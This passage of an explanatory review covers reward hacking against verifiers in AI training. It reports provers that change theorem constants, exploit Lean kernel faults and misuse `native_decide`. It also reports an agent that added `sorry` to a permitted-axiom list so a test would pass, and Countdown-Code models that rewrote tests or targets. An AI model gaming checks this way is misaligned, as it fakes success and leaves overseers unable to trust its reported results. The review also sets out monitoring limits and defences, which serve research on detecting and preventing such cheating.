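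For example, one competition problem uses the number 2025. If the file stores that number under a name, a prover can cheat by changing its value to 15, so that the difference between two expressions is always zero. The text of the theorem stays the same, but the theorem is now easy to prove. The prover itself creates this misformalisation, after any review of the original statement.

To detect such changes, the team wrote a program that converts both the problem and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which show how the parts of the code fit together. It compares the trees and looks for forbidden changes. The team then restarted training from step 80 with this check in the reward. They compared the two models on 1,024 training problems:

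| Tests passed | Before the fix (step 100) | After the fix (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Theorem also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| Syntax trees also match the rules | 286 | 499 |

The first model had more proofs that passed the original two tests than the second, 999 against 702, but far fewer that also passed the stricter check. If every proof that failed the stricter check was invalid, 713 of the first model's 999 accepted proofs were errors, a hacked share of 0.71. Blocking the patterns lowered the number of proofs that passed the original two tests by 30% and raised the number that passed all three by 74%.

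The repair did not remove every suspicious proof. Of the second model's 702 passes under the old tests, 203 (29%) still failed the new one. Its training restarted from about the point where the surge began, so it may already have learned some of the tricks. The syntax check also covers only nine known tricks, so the remaining 499 proofs are all valid only if the model had not found another.

### An audit of published proofs

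The proofs developers publish look much cleaner. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audited 635 proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. It found no uses of `sorry` and no extra axioms except those Lean adds when a proof relies on its compiler.

A stricter test also disallowed the compiler axioms. All 438 DeepSeek proofs passed, as did 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs. The other 11 used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. This can save a lot of time, but users must trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that faults in compiled code have already produced proofs of false statements.

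GasStationManager had also found eleven Kimina proofs that used `native_decide`. These proofs may well be sound. GasStationManager examined one of them with o3's help, and that proof used the tactic only to count the members of a small set.

The clean result for DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the `apply?` proof that others found among its miniF2F solutions. Yang and colleagues may have audited a different release, or a list of axioms may not reveal a problem when the theorem itself is missing.

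There is less conflict with the LongCat figures, because developers choose which proofs to publish, whereas the LongCat team had its models write proofs for 1,024 training problems as a test and counted the failures too. MiniF2F also contains many school-level problems that a good prover can solve honestly, whereas the false proofs in Vamshi and Yang's audit came from the harder PutnamBench. An audit of solved easy problems is therefore weak evidence of how often a prover cheats on hard ones. The files that Goedel-Prover-V2's developers released as miniF2F proofs cannot be evidence either way, because they contain only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

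### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In all these training cases, the kernel either worked correctly or never got to check the proof. As late as December 2025, Rute (2025) wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look believable. The following summer, people using AI tools found several faults in the kernel itself.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. He had used AI to produce it and knew that it was invalid. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you halve it when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep doing the same to each result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

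The invalid proof exploited how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a definition that builds objects from simpler ones, as the natural numbers are built from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. In a nested type, objects can contain collections of objects of the same type, like folders that hold lists of folders. The kernel failed to check part of some nested definitions.

A malicious program could use this fault to prove a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies every statement, the program could also have "proved" the Collatz conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis. In Schaul's system, an agent that found this trick could have earned a point for every statement in C.

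According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the exploit worked even against comparator, the strictest of the four recommended checks. Users could add nanoda, an independently written kernel that did not have this fault. But nanoda had an unrelated fault, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* confirms that the false disproof passed Lean and then nanoda.

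According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released a new version of Lean the same day. For the three days before the fix, the disproof was public and the recommended checks accepted it.

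Other faults became known around the same time. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one that Lean's developers fixed six days before Gopinathan's report. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists several more, including one that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after using the company's internal models. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof with blue ticks beside it. The security company had found the fault, which was outside the kernel, while testing GPT-5.6 for code review.

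| Made public in 2026 | Location of the fault | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July (Hulin) | Kernel | Comparator was not affected |
| 25 July (Kumar) | Kernel, nested inductive types | Got past comparator, and past nanoda with the help of a second fault |
| 21 August (finder not named) | Kernel, test of whether an expression is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 21 August (Selsam) | Kernel, record of earlier comparisons | Nanoda caught both exploits |
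| 9 September (Trail of Bits) | A function that handles text | The editor showed blue ticks |

None of these is a confirmed case of a model finding a kernel fault in order to earn a reward. Kumar knew what he was publishing, and Hulin and Trail of Bits reported what they had found. OpenAI's case is less clear because the release notes credit its internal models without stating whether somebody had asked them to look for faults or a model had first used one in training. The difference matters more for estimating how often training leads to such exploits than for judging whether a model could find one, since current models evidently can with some direction.

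### How well the defences work

The easiest defence is to check the axioms a proof uses against a permitted list, which would have exposed the hidden gaps that Vamshi and Yang found. This check does not catch changed definitions or faults in the kernel, and it works only if the agent cannot edit the permitted list.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which an automatic test accepted an unfinished proof. On 20 May 2026 the test failed because one of the theorems depended on an unfinished lemma. Instead of proving the lemma, an AI agent assigned to repair the code made the test pass by adding `sorry` to the list of permitted axioms. An audit noticed the change 14 minutes later, and a later update restored the list and proved the lemma. This was the only recorded case in the project, and it involved no reward training.

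Comparator deals with many of LongCat's patterns because the trusted statement is in a file the prover cannot change. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that it does not cover everything, citing the `apply?` fault as an example. That example is debatable, since comparator looks for the finished theorem in the exported proof and should detect if it is missing. Comparator's dependence on the kernel, which the Collatz case exposed, is a more serious limit.

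Strict checks also take time, and a training run may need to check millions of proofs. Rute proposed using a fast check during training and a rigorous one for final results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest possible checks in the reward itself. The LongCat case supports their view, because a rigorous check at the end would have rejected the false proofs only after the model had learned to write them. Rute also suggested running the slower check periodically to find faults in the fast one, which would limit the damage and take less time than checking every proof strictly.

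Running several kernels helps most against accidental errors. If two kernels each wrongly accept one faulty proof in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in 100 million. That figure holds only if faulty proofs are submitted at random. An agent that searches for accepted proofs can combine two unrelated tricks in one file, as Kumar did, or find a mistake that both kernels share, like one of the August faults. A later page of the Lean Language Reference still recommends nanoda alongside comparator, which is reasonable because each extra kernel makes the search harder.

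Proving a kernel correct would be better still. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a kernel written in Lean, with proofs that parts of it are correct. That work uncovered a soundness bug, which the developers fixed. Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean does not have the August fault that nanoda shared. But even a complete proof would cover only the kernel, and DeepSeek's and LongCat's models exploited faults elsewhere.

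GasStationManager suggested a different kind of test, which is to plant false statements among the training problems. If the verifier accepts a proof of one, something in the system must be broken. The builders could also include a statement together with its negation and see whether the agent "proves" both. These tests don't require knowing how the fault works, so they could reveal tricks nobody has thought of.

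The trap works only if the agent tries to prove a false statement. Rute thought a language model might not try to prove an obviously false statement but might try a less obvious one. DeepSeek's miniF2F proof would not have triggered a trap on its own, because the theorem was true.

GasStationManager also worried that if builders discard every model a trap catches, they may be left with models that have learned to avoid traps. Suppose 100 training runs produce 60 honest models, 30 that cheat on any statement and ten that cheat only when a statement looks true. The traps catch the 30, and discarding them lowers the share of cheating models from 40% to 14% (ten of the remaining 70), but the traps can't detect those ten. If the builders then train new models from the remaining models, they may pass on the selective cheating.

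GasStationManager did not know whether this would happen in practice and offered no experiment to test it. The risk should be smaller if the builders use the invalid proof they caught to find and fix the fault in the verifier, then retrain from a point before the cheating began. If they discard the model without fixing the verifier, the next model can earn reward by exploiting the same fault.

### A bet on expert scrutiny

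In September 2026 two specialists in formal verification bet $256, with the winnings going to charity, on whether people would notice a flawed proof that had passed automatic checks. They bet on whether, within a year, somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that claims a significant result and passes comparator but is flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining the proof, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to find. A subtle error in the formal statement or a fault in Lean would count.

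The specialist betting that it will happen has about eight years' experience in formal methods. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean, that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that as models become more capable, they will find tricks that are harder to spot. He does not count the Collatz disproof as an example, because anyone who reviewed it could find the trick.

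His opponent writes and reviews Lean's extension programs for a living. He also expects more faults and more cheating, so the two disagree mainly about detection. He argues that exploits tend to be brittle. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean's normal operation also has to use distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for. Comparator exports the proof as plain data, so experts can examine it with many tools without running the suspect program.

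These are good reasons to expect experts to find a flaw eventually, but the size of a proof matters when they have only 48 hours. The second specialist admits that a small exploit could be hard to find in an enormous proof, and that he has given less attention to errors in the formal statement. His case also depends on an active community of human experts. A closed system has no such community and would give the reward as soon as its verifier accepted the proof.

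The bet runs until September 2027. It covers results like the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in which checks have so far found no error. If that proof also passes comparator and somebody now finds a flaw in it, the first specialist should win, because experts have already had far longer than 48 hours.

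## How training on an imperfect checker multiplies accepted errors

Because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, a fault in the verifier that affects few outputs at first can affect a large share of them later. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this happens by holding an imperfect verifier fixed and tracking how the mix of accepted outputs changes during training.

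### Correct, wrong and rejected outputs

Every output belongs to one of three groups:

- G, the correct outputs, all of which the verifier accepts
- H, the accepted errors
- N, the outputs that the verifier rejects.

An agent's output is correct and accepted with probability p_G, wrong but accepted with probability p_H, and rejected with probability p_N. The probability of acceptance is p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong, is q = p_H / p. If 60% of an agent's outputs are correct and accepted, 20% are wrong but accepted, and 20% are rejected, then p = 0.8 and q = 0.25.

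The reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for any other, so the average reward is p, the fraction of outputs accepted. An agent with 10% correct outputs and 70% accepted errors also has an average reward of 0.8. The reward therefore does not favour the first agent over the second, although the first is correct six times as often.

The probability of a correct output is p_G = p(1 − q). Over a short stretch of training, it changes by

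(1 − q) × (change in p) − p × (change in q).

The first part is the gain from having more outputs accepted, and the second is the loss from a larger share of accepted outputs being wrong. When the loss is larger than the gain, correctness falls even though reward rises. For example, if p goes from 0.80 to 0.84 while q goes from 0.25 to 0.35, correctness drops from 0.60 to about 0.55. The proxy and the goal then rank the agent before and after the change in opposite orders, as in Skalse's definition, and here training itself has produced the two versions.

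### The condition for growth

To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues assume that training continuously moves the model's weights in the direction g that raises p fastest. This leaves out the randomness in real training, which comes from estimating g from a limited number of sampled outputs.

Each group also has a direction of its own. Let s_G be the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of p_G fastest, and define s_H and s_N in the same way. The dot product of two directions multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, so it is positive when the directions broadly agree. As the weights move along g, group H grows at the proportional rate s_H · g and group G at the rate s_G · g. The hacked share therefore grows exactly when

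(s_H − s_G) · g > 0.

The three probabilities always add up to 1, which ties the directions together and gives

g = p(1 − p) [(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)].

Substituting this into the inequality and dropping the positive factor p(1 − p) leaves the growth condition:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs, and negative if they work against accepted errors. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It is proportional to q because q is the share of accepted errors among the outputs that training reinforces.

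Hack bias can create a feedback loop, since a larger hacked share strengthens the term that makes that share grow. The loop is not inevitable, because the directions change as the model learns, so the condition for the loop can hold at one moment and fail later.

### The simplest case

The smallest example has one possible output in each group and one adjustable number for each output. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Moya and colleagues derive a general formula for the growth rate in this case, and the probabilities below are invented to illustrate it.

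The directions s_H and s_G differ by +1 in the entry for H and −1 in the entry for G, so the squared length of the difference is 2. The leakage is −1. The growth condition becomes

−1 + 2q > 0,

so the hacked share grows only when it is already above one half.

Training multiplies accepted errors because it favours the accepted outputs that the agent already produces often. The climb raises the number for each accepted output at a rate equal to its probability times (1 − p). If the agent produces the accepted error seven times as often as the correct output, the error's number rises seven times as fast.

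| Probabilities of G, H, N | Hacked share q | Rate of change of p | Rate of change of p_G | Direction of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 33% | +0.0896 | +0.0704 | Falls |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 60% | +0.0950 | +0.0320 | Rises |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 87.5% | +0.0456 | −0.0048 | Rises |

The reward rises in every row, and correctness falls only in the third. In the first row, accepted errors become more common at a rate of 0.0192, but correct outputs increase faster. In the second row, the hacked share grows, but correctness improves because the agent has many rejected outputs left to convert.

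The same algebra applies whatever the reason an accepted output fails the observer. If G contains only theorems that are useful for the Riemann hypothesis, then H contains every other accepted theorem, including the sound ones. In the earlier example with 18 useful results among 1,000 points, unwanted theorems made up 98% of what the verifier accepted. Training would push that share higher in a system this simple.

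### Why shared weights matter

A language model uses the same weights to produce all of its outputs, so reinforcing one proof also changes the probability of similar proofs. This can let accepted errors spread from a much lower starting share than if training adjusted each output's probability separately.

Moya and colleagues show how with a small artificial problem. There are eight prompts, each with 16 possible responses in every group. Four numerical features describe each response, and training adjusts one weight per feature. Two of the features matter here:

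| Group | Average first feature | Average second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 1 | −1 |
| Accepted errors | 1 | +1 |
| Rejected outputs | 0 | −0.5 |

The features have no meaning in the experiment, but suppose the second records how heavily a proof relies on a certain tactic, compared with a typical proof. Accepted errors would then rely on it a lot, correct proofs very little, and rejected attempts somewhat less than usual.

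With a hacked share of 0.3, the second feature averages 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4 across accepted outputs, slightly above the average of −0.5 across rejected ones. Training moves the agent towards features common among accepted outputs and away from those common among rejected ones, so it slightly encourages the tactic. This favours errors over correct proofs, even though most accepted proofs are correct.

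In the growth condition, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 4q at the start, so the hacked share grows from any starting value above 0.25. Moya and colleagues began one set of runs at q = 0.3, with two-thirds of outputs accepted. Acceptance and the hacked share both rose, while correctness improved at first and later declined. Correctness fell throughout the runs that started at q = 0.5, while reward and correctness both kept improving in those that started at q = 0.1. A small neural network that learned its own features showed the same three patterns.

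They also changed the average of the rejected outputs' second feature while keeping p and q at the same starting values. When the average was −1.5, the leakage was +1 and correctness soon began to fall, but when it was +0.5, the leakage was −3 and correctness did not decline. The features of an agent's rejected outputs can therefore determine whether its accepted errors spread. If leakage is positive and the agent produces any accepted errors, the hacked share starts to grow, however small it is.

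### What the training record can reveal

If developers could measure q during training, they would know when to stop. They usually have a record of the prompts, the outputs, the verifier's verdicts and the model's weights. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of this kind cannot guarantee any of three things.

The first is detection, which means finding out whether any accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose two worlds have the same model, problems and verifier, but every accepted output is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. If training runs in both with the same random choices, the model writes the same first batch of outputs, and the verifier returns the same verdicts because its rules are the same. The updates are therefore identical, and so is every later batch.

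The two training records match in every detail. Any alarm that uses only the record must sound in both worlds or in neither, so it either raises a false alarm or misses the errors. A randomized alarm does no better, because it sounds equally often in both worlds. If it catches errors 90% of the time, it also goes off in 90% of error-free runs.

The second task, identification, is working out which accepted outputs are wrong. Knowing that errors exist does not help. We can divide the accepted outputs into two piles and imagine two worlds, one where only the first pile is correct and one where only the second is. Both worlds produce the same record, so a monitor gives the same answer about any output in both. That answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one of them the monitor has at least a 50% chance of error.

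The third task, selective control, is to make accepted errors rarer without making correct outputs rarer. The same swap rules out a guarantee of this, because an adjustment that suppresses the first pile removes errors in one world and correct outputs in the other.

This applies to common precautions such as penalising a model for moving far from its starting point. The penalty limits how much the model can worsen or improve, but it does not steer training towards correct outputs. Moya and colleagues tested another precaution, a penalty on steep slopes in the reward. At the strongest setting, training was selective at less than a quarter of the recorded times if group G was the correct one, and never if group H was. With no penalty, it was never selective if G was correct and always selective if H was.

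A closed system is in this position permanently because its record never includes the observer's judgement. Any information it has about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts must come from what its builders put in before closing it.

### How strong the assumptions are

The impossibility results assume that nobody has prior knowledge of which outputs are likely to be wrong. Every way of labelling the accepted outputs as correct or wrong is therefore possible, including one in which a clear, short proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is an error. Real developers have some of this knowledge. When LongCat's pass rate jumped around step 80, the jump alone was consistent with a real improvement. The team found the cheating because they could read the proofs and knew what a proof should look like.

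Builders can put some of this knowledge into a closed system. For example, an accepted proof of one of GasStationManager's planted false statements would show that at least one accepted output is wrong. Moya and colleagues agree that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. Their results rule out a guarantee for every possible labelling, but they don't show that monitoring is useless.

A second assumption is that the verifier never rejects a correct output, but proof checkers reject valid proofs that exceed a time limit. Correctness can then change for reasons that p and q do not capture, though the growth condition still describes the accepted outputs. The impossibility results also still hold, since allowing wrong rejections only adds to the uncertainty.

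We must also assume that the verifier and the mix of problems stay fixed. Developers often break this assumption by repairing a verifier during training, as LongCat's did. A closed system with an unchanging proof checker fits the assumption better, but not perfectly. We can treat the statement that Schaul's agent chooses to prove as part of its output, but the agent earns no more points for a theorem once it has proved it. A trick would therefore keep earning points only if it also worked on new theorems.

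The growth condition is exact only for continuous training with an exactly known gradient. In the artificial problem, training in separate steps closely matched the continuous version, with differences of about 0.01 at the largest step size tested. Training a language model also involves sampled outputs and more complicated update rules, so Moya and colleagues tested a language model directly.

### A language model with an answer to copy

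The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. For instance, if the rules turn 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, then 122112 becomes 12 21 21 12 12 21. An answer is correct only if all six pairs are right, but the verifier checked only the last one. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint earned the full reward for a wrong answer.

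The researchers first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on examples of all three groups: 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, using a common method called GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested the results on new prompts:

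| | Before reinforcement learning | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have been delighted. All five runs moved in the same direction, after only 320 sampled answers each. A different starting mixture, with 40% correct answers, 40% copied hints and 20% rejected answers, ended at 98.8% acceptance and 0.5% correctness. (Giving the training some labels of which accepted answers were correct reversed the trend.)

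The experiment confirms that the mechanism can operate in a language model, but provides little evidence of how often it does. Moya and colleagues built the verifier to miss most mistakes, put a usable wrong answer in every prompt and taught the model to copy it. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong when reinforcement learning began.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

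Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a weakness that a verifier could more easily have by accident. Each task describes some trains, including which ones travel east, and the model must find a logical rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the task.

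A model can pass this check by listing the trains that go east instead of finding a rule. To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and test the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that names "train0" fails because no train has that name anymore.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained for about 500 steps and differed only in their reward. One got its reward from the ordinary verifier and the other from the stricter check with new names. In the copy trained on the ordinary verifier, the rewards under both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero.

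Because only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the weak check caused the shortcuts. The hacked share grew, but genuine performance stalled instead of collapsing, so the result is closer to the case where correctness holds steady than to the digit task. The result comes from only one model size and one kind of puzzle.

Helff and colleagues gave finished models 1,000 tasks each and counted how often they used the same shortcut. GPT-5 used it four times, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano used it 368 times. GPT-5 mini never used it at its lowest reasoning setting but used it more than 80 times at its highest. Most of the shortcuts came on the harder half of the tasks, where a genuine rule was difficult to find.

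None of the models trained without RLVR took the shortcut, which Helff and colleagues read as a sign that RLVR is responsible. This comparison is weaker evidence than their controlled experiment because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts, but OLMo 3.1, a later version of the larger one with more of the same training, took 13.

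### From one per cent of examples to nearly every answer

The hacked share began above one half in the digit task, but *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can start far lower. In the paper's task, a model must combine numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests the solution, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

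The researchers first applied reinforcement learning to eight models without any preparation. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. One of the models that cheated was given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57. It calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

In the next experiment, Khalifa and colleagues first trained models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to prepare training data. About 1.2% of these solutions involved cheating, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. After this initial training, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not cheated before, learned to rewrite the test. By the end, it cheated on 96% of puzzles, and its genuine success rate had fallen.

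When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The small fraction of bad examples had therefore led this model to cheat. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar result on the same task with 10% cheating examples, where a model trained with ordinary RLVR quickly learned to exploit the test.

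The simplest case, in which a hacked share below one half shrinks, does not easily explain the rise from about 1%. The hack bias is tiny at such a low share, so if the growth condition applies, leakage must have been positive or very close to zero. Something about learning to solve the puzzles or to return well-formed files must also have made the model more likely to rewrite the test. This is only an inference, because Khalifa and colleagues did not measure leakage.

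Susceptibility also varied a good deal between models. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same preparation, hardly ever cheated. In a test on three smaller models, with 2,000 examples each time, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made cheating start earlier and, for two of the models, raised the final rate.

The cheating carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests before any of this training, and in 38% afterwards. It wrote programs that returned the expected answers for the visible tests, rather than rewriting the test as it had before. Another language model classified which solutions were cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

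These results matter for self-improving provers because many of them learn from their own accepted outputs, including every error the verifier accepts. The filter that Khalifa and colleagues used also kept such errors. The comparison is limited mainly because their models could edit the test itself, which a well-protected proof checker does not allow.

### An everyday verifier

Some verifiers are imperfect because they check only the part of a task that is easy to check. If a user asks for an explanation that contains exactly five numbers, a program can count the numbers but cannot measure whether the explanation is good. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards of this kind, using a public dataset of about 95,000 prompts.

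Across five set-ups, the average score for following the checked instructions rose from 27 to 45 out of 100. The average quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 10, and quality fell in every set-up. In three pairs of publicly released OLMo 3 models, the version trained by RLVR also followed more of the checked instructions but gave worse answers. Language models rated the quality, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But developers use these rewards in practice, and nobody designed them to be hacked.

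### Errors that did not spread

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found no such growth. MBPP, a widely used set of programming problems, has about three tests per problem, so wrong programs sometimes pass. A later project added about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and trained models on 250 of the problems, rewarding some runs with the original tests and others with the additional ones.

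Zhang examined all 2,821 of the main model's programs that passed the original tests and were rewarded but failed the additional tests, and judged about 48% to be actually wrong. The rate of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and it did not grow in two other models either. On new problems, models trained on the additional tests did better by only 0.2 percentage points, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference.

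Randomness does not explain why accepted errors did not grow. Zhang cites research in which RLVR lost little when up to 15% of verdicts were randomly wrong, since such mistakes tend to average out. But a fixed set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so training could have reinforced it. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang does not claim that larger models or much longer training would give the same result. However, accepted errors also did not grow when training ran for twice as many steps.

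The wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the problems, and the untrained models already wrote the same ones. In the largest group of accepted errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. A bug that passes the tests for one problem probably helps little on the next, whereas rewriting the test in Countdown-Code works on every puzzle. This could explain why accepted errors spread in Countdown-Code but not in the other experiment.

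If so, the faults in a proof-checking system carry different risks. An agent that exploits a misplaced bracket in a single statement learns little it could use elsewhere. A fault like the one in `apply?`, or a kernel bug that proves a contradiction, could let the agent earn a point for almost any statement. Misformalisation becomes a similar risk if the same mistake recurs in many statements, because an agent could then learn to look for contradictory hypotheses before it tries to prove anything.

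## Judges that the system trains or supplies itself

Most goals have nothing like a proof checker. No program can confirm that a lemma is important or that a piece of advice is sound, and even a simple mathematics question can't be checked automatically if nobody has recorded the answer. A closed system with such a goal must supply its own critic, and often it can build one only from the model it is training. The critic is then likely to share the agent's mistakes.

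### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest such critic is a vote. The model answers a question many times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Attempts that gave this answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The method often works because there are usually many ways to get a problem wrong, so the wrong attempts are split among different answers and the correct answer is the most common.

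But wrong answers sometimes agree too. Suppose the question is how many zeros there are at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each zero needs a factor of 5 and a factor of 2, and there are plenty of 2s, so we only need to count the 5s. Twenty of the numbers are multiples of 5, and four of those (25, 50, 75 and 100) contribute a second 5, so the correct answer is 24. It is easy to miss the second 5s and answer 20.

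Imagine a model that answers 20 half of the time, 24 in 30% of attempts and something else in the remaining 20%. Assume that it makes enough attempts for 20 to win every vote. Assume also that each round of training doubles the weight of the winning answer, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

| Round | Answers 20 | Answers 24 (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
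| 1 | 66.7% | 20% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The average reward equals the share of attempts that answer 20, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.999 as the model stops giving the correct answer. If the correct answer had been rewarded instead, the same rule would have made the model right 99.8% of the time.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result. When the reward favours the model's most likely answer to a question, training drives the probability of that answer towards 1. Training therefore helps on questions where that answer is correct and does harm where it is wrong.

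### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own majority votes, using 16 problems per training step and 32 attempts at each problem. They repeated the training with three sets of problems and tested the results on unseen competition problems.

The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever of the three sets it trained on. On two of the sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on the true answers eventually produced.

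On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward, which depends on agreement among the model's own answers.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model trained on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a turning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because every attempt ended in 0. The model could still solve these problems, but training had taught it not to report the solution.

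He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared rewards based on votes with rewards based on the model's confidence. Performance rose and then fell with every method. The timing of the fall depended more on the starting model, particularly how well its confidence matched its accuracy, than on engineering choices. Small sets of problems were an exception. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with only 30 problems, a model soon settles on an answer to each one and has nothing more to learn.

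Shafayat and colleagues also tried three remedies. They could tell when to stop training by checking the model against true answers for 1% of the problems. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when they chose those problems by how well the model's answers agreed with each other. Taking all the votes from the original model, before training, kept training stable.

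A closed system could use any of these. Its builders would have to supply the true answers for the 1% in advance, and those problems would have to resemble the system's later problems. Votes from the original model stop the agent from earning a reward by answering 0 to everything, but they also preserve that model's mistakes. If the original model answered that 100! ends in 20 zeros, the agent would learn to answer 20 too.

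### Why wrong votes can do little harm at first

Majority votes work surprisingly well early in training, given that they can reinforce wrong answers. The main reason, which the 100! example leaves out, is that a language model learns from many questions at once and uses the same weights for all of them.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from the other questions. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimate that the update still improved the model's expected accuracy on 82% of those questions.

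This works if the errors have little in common. A hundred unrelated errors of equal size partly cancel, so together they move the weights only about ten times as far as one error (√100 = 10), while a hundred equal updates in the same direction move them a hundred times as far as one. In a large batch, the shared effect of the correct votes can therefore outweigh the effect of the wrong ones.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the true rewards. They compared the model updates produced by the corrupted and true rewards using a cosine, which is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length reduced it to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true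 one. Always answering 0 is an extreme case of a shared error because it works on every question, as rewriting the test did in Countdown-Code.

Training on true answers gave better results than training on votes, even before any collapse. After 20 training steps, Wilson and colleagues had their model answer each test problem 64 times and took the most common answer. That answer was right on 77.2% of problems after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true answers, compared with 74.7% before training. The runs were too short to show whether this model would later collapse as Shafayat's did.

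### Models that write their own questions

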